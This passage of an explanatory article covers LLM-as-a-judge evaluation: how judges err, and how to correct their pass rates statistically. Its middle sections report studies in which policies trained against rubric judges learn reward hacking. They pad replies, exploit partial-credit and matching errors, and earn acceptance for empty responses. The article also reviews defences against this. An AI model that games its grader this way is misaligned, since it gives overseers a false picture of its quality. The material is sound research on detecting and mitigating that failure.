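With those labels, it can choose a voting rule that suits the panel's errors. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. This rule worked because the judges were all too lenient. If they had been too severe, it would have rejected even more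 valid feedback.

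## What happens when systems are optimised against a grader

A judge can score a chatbot's ordinary replies accurately and still fail once the company selects replies for high scores or trains the chatbot to produce them. Suppose one reply in 1,000 gives useless advice but has an odd feature that makes the judge give it a 10. If doctors check a random sample of 200 replies, there is an 82% chance that none has the feature, in which case the judge's measured accuracy will not reflect the flaw. But if the company generates 1,000 replies to a question and shows parents the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature, and the judge will rank that reply at the top.

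Training makes the problem worse because it makes high-scoring replies more common. In reinforcement learning, the model in training, called the policy, writes several replies to each question. A grader scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the replies that scored above average for that question. Once the policy happens to write the useless reply that gets a 10, it becomes more likely to write similar ones, which also get a 10. After enough steps, most of its replies may share the feature that earned the high score. Researchers call this reward hacking. People had to design the nonsense essays that exploited a similar weakness in e-rater, but training can find a grader's errors without anyone looking for them.

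In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system is optimised against a reward model. As training went on, the score from a separate "gold" grader rose and then fell. In 2024, other researchers found that even uninformative responses could win on automatic benchmarks.

A judge can fail in this way even when it has the correct answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. When a simple program checked the answers, training raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 37.5% to 72.9%. When the grader was instead a small language model with access to the correct answers, accuracy fell to 1.9%.

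### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how this happens when the reward comes from a rubric. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. At regular intervals, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded replies to 300 test questions per subject, but they did not use the panel's verdicts in training.

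Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit was wrong according to the whole panel:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier credits ten new criteria of equal weight and all three panel judges reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject does not count as exploitation, which makes the measure conservative.

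| Training verifier | Agreement with panel before training: medicine | Agreement with panel before training: science | Exploitation rate: medicine | Exploitation rate: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate could rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, even if the amount of false credit stays the same. The rewards show that real improvement did stop. With GPT-4o mini as the medical verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

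Scores on HealthBench, which has its own physician-written rubrics, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper says it lost 25% of its gain, but the figures it reports work out to about 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

A conventional validation study might not have predicted such a large difference between the verifiers. Against a separate set of about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, GPT-4o mini scored a macro F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The three panel judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the judges used to check it did. Some of the 15–21% of new credit that the panel rejected may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good graders.

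Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** A criterion requires the reply to advise against aspirin and explain why, and the verifier accepts the advice without the explanation.
- **Treating implied content as explicit (34.6%).** The reply never tells the parent when to see a doctor, but the verifier infers it from a general warning.
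- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion asks for Reye's syndrome, and the verifier accepts any mention of side effects.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same. In the most common subtype, which made up 32.9% of all cases, the criterion had two requirements and the reply met only one. Splitting such criteria in two might prevent many of the errors, but the researchers did not test this.

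### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also earn deserved credit under the rubric while its replies get worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the original model's medical replies with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

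The judges without the rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives their average ratings on the main medical questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical questions: original | Medical questions: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
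| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing more, and the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

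The judges without the rubric had instructions that favoured short replies, so their scores do not settle which model is better. Conciseness and relevance were two of the five qualities they had to rate before giving an overall score. The factual correctness scale counted false claims, so a reply with one or two errors earned a 5 and a reply with three or four earned a 3, regardless of how many correct claims it made. The prompt also told the judges to prefer a short, accurate reply to a longer list with several mistakes.

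The judges' scale counts errors, which matters here because the trained policy's replies made more claims of every kind. As the policy satisfied more of the criteria that reward content, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not (−0.01). If the original model makes ten claims with one error and the trained policy makes thirty with three, both replies are 90% accurate, but the second scores lower on the judges' scale. That may be right for medical advice, since each false claim can do harm, but it depends on how serious the errors are and whether the extra correct claims help the parent.

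The disagreement was also much smaller on HealthBench, where the rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the original model in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner. There is good evidence that the main rubrics failed to penalise padding and additional errors, but it doesn't establish that the trained policy gives worse medical advice overall. To test that, doctors would have to compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and parents could say which replies they understood. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

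### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, and a company with limited time would like to know which one training will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple prediction:

exposure = how often the policy produces the flawed response × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose 4% of a policy's responses have flaw A, and the judge accepts 60% of those. Another 1% have flaw B, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The exposure, meaning the share of all responses that have the flaw and are accepted, is 2.4% for A and 0.9% for B. If the policy writes 256 responses per training step, the judge will reward flaw A about six times and flaw B about twice. The policy should therefore exploit A first, although an audit of the judge alone would rank B as the worse flaw.

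The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of response that contained no real attempt at an answer. The model almost never wrote such responses by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. They varied the number of examples of each kind so that the most common kinds were not always the ones the judge accepted most often.

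The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six further runs, the researchers included just two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different flaws would be exploited first. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

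A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. On the policy's ordinary responses, one judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, while the original model it was developed from, also used as a judge, had 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the original model in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the flawed responses on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. The balanced accuracy figures did not reflect this weakness because the ordinary responses hardly ever contained these flaws.

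All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others for the same problem. With eight responses per problem, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets an advantage of:

advantage = √[7(1 − q) / 8q]

The larger the advantage, the more training reinforces the response. If the judge accepts two of the eight responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of 1.62, compared with 0.72 if it accepts five. A false acceptance therefore has more effect on a hard problem, where few honest attempts succeed. A company that trains its chatbot on difficult medical questions should expect the same problem, at least if it uses this algorithm.

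Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs with two flaws, the second flaw later replaced the first, because the judge accepted it more often and the policy was still producing it. Blocking a known flaw gave little protection. When the researchers blocked the first flaw the policy had exploited in two of the main runs, the policy exploited another one, only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

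The 12-out-of-12 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those runs started from only three versions of the policy. Exposure was also only modestly better than the judge's acceptance rate alone at predicting whether a policy would exploit a given flaw at all. The scores were 0.974 and 0.937, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The larger limitation is that the researchers had to plant the flaws. In 174,760 responses from the original policy, they found only 19 of any of the 14 kinds, and they saw no exploitation in the three control runs without planted flaws. Planted responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, though they made up less than 4% in the six runs with two flaws. All the policies were small, and a larger one might discover flaws that nobody has listed. Exposure is a good way to rank known flaws, but low exposure for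 all of them does not show that a judge is safe to train against.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. On an instruction-following task, it started sooner when the feature had tended to occur in successful replies early in training. For example, if good replies about childhood illness often contain reassuring phrases, training for good replies will also make those phrases more common, and the policy will soon learn to exploit any bonus the judge gives for the phrases themselves.

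### How much the defences helped

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger verifier cut the number of wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh and prevented most of the late decline on HealthBench. It also reduced the damage from incomplete rubrics. According to judges without the rubric, training lowered overall quality by 2.26 points with the weak medical verifier and 0.95 with the strong one.

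But a larger or newer model is not always a better judge. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 35B accepted one kind of empty response on 84.7% of problems. A much smaller judge, built specifically to check answers, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited that judge. Before training, the company should therefore test its judge on bad replies written to look good, as well as on the chatbot's normal replies.

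A held-out grader, which scores the policy's replies but is not used to reward it, can show when training has gone wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out grader. Claude cost at least 20 times as much, so it graded replies only every 20 steps. The test questions and rubrics also differed from those in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%.

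A held-out grader that is always ten points too generous would still show when the policy starts to get worse. But if its errors change with the policy's style, for instance because it marks long replies down, its score could fall without a real decline in quality. A held-out grader that shares the training judge's weakness could miss a real decline, so it should come from a different model family than the judge. The company should also not use it to choose between too many versions of the chatbot, because that would favour versions that the grader overrates.

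Yang and colleagues also proposed rubric dropout, which removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step to make the reward harder to exploit. All replies to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison is fair. If half of the criteria drop out, a policy that adds headings to satisfy "well organised" earns credit for them on only about half of the steps. Useful content also earns credit less often, so the average direction of training hardly changes. The researchers suggest that the extra noise slows learning from any single criterion more than it slows broad improvement, but they present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

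The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Score | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Peak | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine | Late average | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | Peak | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science | Late average | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have scored higher than continuing with dropout, by about one point in medicine and ten in science. These differences are probably slightly too large, because a peak is the best of many noisy measurements. Dropout is therefore most useful when the company has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

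The medical gains may also be noise, because the researchers ran most settings only once. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 50% dropout appeared to raise the late medical average from 23.2 to 26.2, the largest medical gain in the study, but a second run with the same setting scored only 23.1. Results also varied between runs when the researchers compared dropping similar criteria together with dropping them separately. For this model, the paper reports a 2.8-point advantage in medicine for dropping them together, based on the later run of each method, but in the earlier runs that method scored 1.1 points lower. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are larger and more convincing, although they also come from single runs.

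Early stopping requires a signal other than the training reward, which usually keeps rising. A held-out grader can provide one, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second grader. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten replies to each question, and calculated how probable the same replies would be without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric, these replies become more probable without it. When this probability stopped rising, the panel's reward had usually peaked too. In three medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at this point fell at most 0.13 percentage points short of the panel's best reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward was highest. However, this signal depends on the same rubric, so it cannot detect problems with a quality that the rubric leaves out.

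A more common defence is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model. In the mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, this penalty raised the final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. Their own method, gradient regularisation, raised it to 67.8%, still below the 72.9% reached when a program checked the model's answers. The method discourages policies for which a small change would sharply change the reward, on the theory that false rewards often form narrow peaks. It might not help with a broad bias, such as a tendency to score long replies higher.

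Even with these defences, the medical company would not know whether its final chatbot gives good advice, so doctors should grade a new sample of replies from the version the company plans to release. The chatbot may no longer write replies like the ones they labelled before training, so the judge's error rates on those earlier replies may no longer apply.

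## Estimating true performance from an imperfect grader

After doctors grade a new sample of the chatbot's replies, the company can use their labels both to check the judge and to correct its pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 test replies. In a separate calibration set of 200 replies, the doctors found 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge passes 90 of the correct replies, so its sensitivity is 0.9, and fails 70 of the incorrect ones, so its specificity is 0.7.

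### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judge passes some replies because they are correct and others because it misses their mistakes. If θ is the true share of correct replies, then:

expected pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

This judge's expected raw pass rate is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), or 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the share of replies that are correct. A chatbot that was always wrong would still pass 30% of the time, and a perfect one would pass only 90% of the time. The raw rate is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when it is above. A true gap of 10 points between two chatbots also shrinks to 6.

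Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

The chatbot is therefore correct about half the time, although the judge passed 60% of its replies. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

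The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 passes correct and incorrect replies at the same rate, so its pass rate contains no information about θ. Unlike kappa, J doesn't depend on how common correct replies are. The judge that passed 75 of 80 good answers and 15 of 20 bad ones agreed with the doctors 80% of the time, but its J was only 0.19.

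### Most of the uncertainty comes from calibration

The corrected rate inherits errors from the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the raw pass rate on n test replies, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect replies, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. In the example, the variance is (0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36, or 0.00275, which gives a 95% interval of 0.50 ± 0.10. The calibration set contributes about three-quarters of the variance, so even judging an unlimited number of test replies would narrow the interval only to ± 0.09.

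An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 0.57 to 0.63. It would be narrower than one that accounts for them, but it would exclude the corrected rate of 0.50.

Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts before computing the interval, which makes it more accurate for small samples. In this example, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60. They tested the method in simulations with the example's sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, at 21 true rates from 0 to 1. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates, while the interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few of them.

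They also propose a rule for dividing the calibration labels between incorrect and correct replies:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

An evaluator first labels a small pilot set, such as ten correct and ten incorrect replies, to estimate the judge's error rates. In the example, the rule gives 107 incorrect and 93 correct replies, which hardly changes the interval. If the judge had passed only 35% of the test replies, the rule would give 153 incorrect and 47 correct replies, and the interval would shrink from about ± 0.15 to ± 0.12.

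This rule is hard to follow because the company doesn't know which replies are incorrect until doctors have labelled them. If one reply in ten is incorrect, doctors have to label about 1,000 to find 100 incorrect ones. The company could write incorrect replies itself, but those might be easier for the judge to catch than the chatbot's real mistakes.

On real data, Lee and colleagues estimated how often six older models won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data. The intervals were wide, roughly ±0.09 to ±0.13.

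Correcting the win rates did not always improve the ranking of the six models. This table shows how often the estimated ranking matched the human one exactly:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw win rates already ranked the models well, so correcting them with few labels mostly added noise. The correction helped when more labels were available.

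### Prediction-powered inference

The company could instead measure the judge's average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this approach for any machine-learning system whose predictions are cheap but imperfect. For an average, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled replies − average of (judge's score − human score) on the labelled replies

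On the 200 labelled replies, the judge passes 120 (90 correct and 30 incorrect) and the doctors pass 100, so the judge's pass rate is 0.10 too high. Subtracting this from 0.60 gives 0.50, the same result as the Rogan-Gladen correction. The 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

In this formula, n is the number of labelled replies and N is the number of unlabelled ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

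The method also works for scores on a scale, where it shifts the judge's average in the same way as Sunkavalli's simplest calibration of essay scores. Extending the Rogan-Gladen correction to such a scale requires estimating, for replies that deserve each score, how often the judge gives each possible score. A ten-point scale has 100 combinations of deserved and given scores, and some may be too rare to estimate.

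When the judge is poor, subtracting its average error can add more noise than it removes. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled replies − judge's average on the labelled replies)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the doctors', and is 0.52 in the example. If J is close to zero, the best λ is too, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the doctors' labels.

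The table compares the methods on the example, treating the 200 labelled replies as a random sample of the same kind of replies as the other 1,000:

| Method | 95% interval around 0.50 |
|---|---|
| Doctors' labels alone | ± 0.069 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ± 0.103 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 0.068 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.52 | ± 0.057 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than discarding the judge, because it uses the doctors' labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Half of the labelled replies were correct, which is direct evidence about θ that prediction-powered inference uses and the Rogan-Gladen correction does not.

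### When the labelled replies differ from the test replies

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the labelled replies come from a different version of the chatbot. Suppose the doctors had labelled replies from an older version that was right 25% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would pass 45% of those replies, overestimating accuracy by 0.20. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that 0.20 from the new version's pass rate and estimate its accuracy at 0.40 instead of the correct 0.50. If the older version had been right 75% of the time, the judge's average error would be zero and the estimate would be 0.60. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.50 in both cases because the judge's sensitivity and specificity did not change.

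Lee and colleagues use this difference to argue for the Rogan-Gladen correction. In large samples, the correction stays accurate even if the share of correct replies differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's pass rate for correct replies is the same in both sets, and so is its pass rate for incorrect replies. For the basic version of their method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, though they extend it to some kinds of change between the sets.

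Lee and colleagues call their assumption mild and realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. But a judge with a fixed prompt can still have different error rates on different replies. A newer chatbot may make more plausible-sounding mistakes, and training against the judge favours the mistakes it misses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could break the assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for different groups of replies, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into its estimates, and one version of its method lets those rates vary between kinds of output.

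Neither method can correct mistakes in the doctors' own labels. The company should keep the calibration replies separate from any it used to write the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge's measured error will probably be lower than its true error.

### A false lead between two equal chatbots

Reusing one calibration set for several chatbots would save a lot of labelling, but it can bias the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose a company measures the judge's sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.7) on Chatbot X's replies and applies them to Chatbot Y. Both chatbots are right 50% of the time, but Y's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity on Y's replies is only 0.6. The correction would therefore overestimate Y's accuracy.

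| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Rate after X's correction | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Rate after its own correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction divides Y's raw lead of 5 points by J, which is 0.6, so Y appears to lead by about 8 points. With 1,000 test replies from each chatbot, the 95% interval for the corrected lead would run from about 1 to 16 points, so the company would conclude that Y is significantly better. Testing more replies would narrow the interval around the false lead.

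Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this bias:

bias for Y = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

The changes are Y's values minus X's, J is the value measured on X, and θ is Y's true share of correct replies. In the example, the bias is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.083 (8.3 percentage points). If both chatbots were right 90% of the time, the same fall in specificity would create a false lead of less than 2 points, because Y would give fewer wrong replies that the judge could mark as correct.

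Prediction-powered inference does not help if the company still uses one calibration set for both chatbots. When the two chatbots have the same sensitivity and specificity, the gap in their raw pass rates is J times the true gap. To recover the true gap from labels on X alone, the company would have to set λ to 1/J. Fiedler shows that this makes the estimate identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the same amplification.

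### Confident errors on MMLU-Pro

To see how much error rates vary between real models, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The answer key supplied the gold labels. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. This table gives Youden's J for each model's answers:

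| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.25 to 0.02 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.46 to −0.13 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.51 to −0.19 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.15 to 0.07 |
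| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.21 to 0.03 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.25 to 0.04 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.18 to 0.05 |

In biology, both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but no more than 3% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, because the judges had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the gold label records only whether the model chose the right option. If Gemma 3 reached the right option through poor reasoning, a judge could follow its instructions and still disagree with the gold label.

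Fiedler then estimated Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in several ways. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a company might do if it had already tested Qwen and wanted to add a new model. The separate corrections used twice as many labels, while the *PPI++* estimates divided the original number between the two models. All figures are in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | *PPI++* |
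|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

Gemma 3 was more accurate in biology, but the raw rates and the shared correction both put Qwen clearly ahead. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction gave a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points for Gemma 3's lead over Qwen. Separate corrections gave an interval of −64 to +53, which was too wide to show which model was better. *PPI++* correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead, and with Mistral Large its interval (+6 to +24) just missed the true value. All the biology estimates depend on one random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set may have shifted both *PPI++*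 results in the same direction.

An accurate estimate of the gap between two models can also hide large errors in the estimates of each model's accuracy. In law, the raw rates from Mistral Large gave Gemma 3 a lead of 2.5 points, very close to the true 2.6. But they put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%, and the errors cancelled in the gap only because they happened to be about the same size.

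Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and confidence intervals for all three. A low J is a warning that any corrected estimate will be unstable. A clear difference in J, as in biology, rules out a shared correction, but finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify one. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still falsely showed one model ahead with high confidence.

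The company's own check could easily miss the problem. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies from each chatbot, the 95% interval for the difference in J between X and Y would run from about −0.06 to 0.26, which includes zero even though the difference is large enough to create the 8-point false lead. Once the company has labels for both chatbots, it should correct each chatbot's score with that chatbot's labels, preferably using *PPI++*. Fiedler found *PPI++* the most reliable method overall, and cites simulations by Yiqun Chen and colleagues in which it was also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, especially when J was low.

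### How many labels a judge can save

If every new chatbot needs its own labels, the judge is only worth using if it greatly reduces their number. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it often cannot. They compare the variance of an estimate from human labels alone with the lowest variance that any unbiased method can reach by adding the judge's verdicts:

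label-saving factor = variance with labels alone / variance with the judge ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so the factor is at most 1.6. This means 200 labels from doctors can be at most as informative as 320 would be without the judge, however many extra replies the judge grades.

The main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

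Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A judge catches 50 of the 100 wrong replies and rejects 50 of the right ones, so it agrees with the doctors on 90% of replies. Its ρ² is 0.20, and 200 labels are worth about 249. If it caught all 100 wrong replies but also rejected 100 right ones, its agreement would still be 90%, but 200 labels would be worth 360.

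The saving can be much smaller when the judge and the model make the same mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, if the model is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, the saving is at most a factor of 1.125. The judge's raw scores would also rank such models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models against its own answers. A model that gets those 80 and ten more right disagrees with the judge on ten questions and scores 90, while a perfect model disagrees on 20 and scores 80.

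Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-bench. It stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no raised the factor, but it still stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it was judging.

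The proof assumes that doctors label a random sample, that the verdicts are pass or fail, and that the method has to estimate the judge's error rate separately for each model. A separate proof covers verdicts given as probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit does not apply to a company that reuses error rates from another chatbot, but that company risks the false lead described above. Sampling by subject, for example, might help a little. Dorner and colleagues analysed MMLU's 57 subjects separately and found that GPT-4 did not reach a factor of 2 in any subject when it judged two stronger models.

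The most promising exception is a task where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A reference answer or a good rubric may help a judge meet this condition when it otherwise would not.

Lee and colleagues later asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than using the same human labels to estimate performance directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, this is possible only when both exceed about 0.85. None of seven judges met the condition for the Chatbot Arena comparisons they tested, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval. These results are consistent with the limit from Dorner and colleagues, which allows some saving in labels and applies only when the judge is no better than the model it grades.

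A chatbot that is nearly good enough to release is a difficult case for both methods. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats the doctors' labels alone only when the chatbot is right between 17% and 83% of the time. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the company would do better to ignore the judge than to use that correction. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ would still help, but 200 labels would give only as precise an estimate as about 268 labels used alone.
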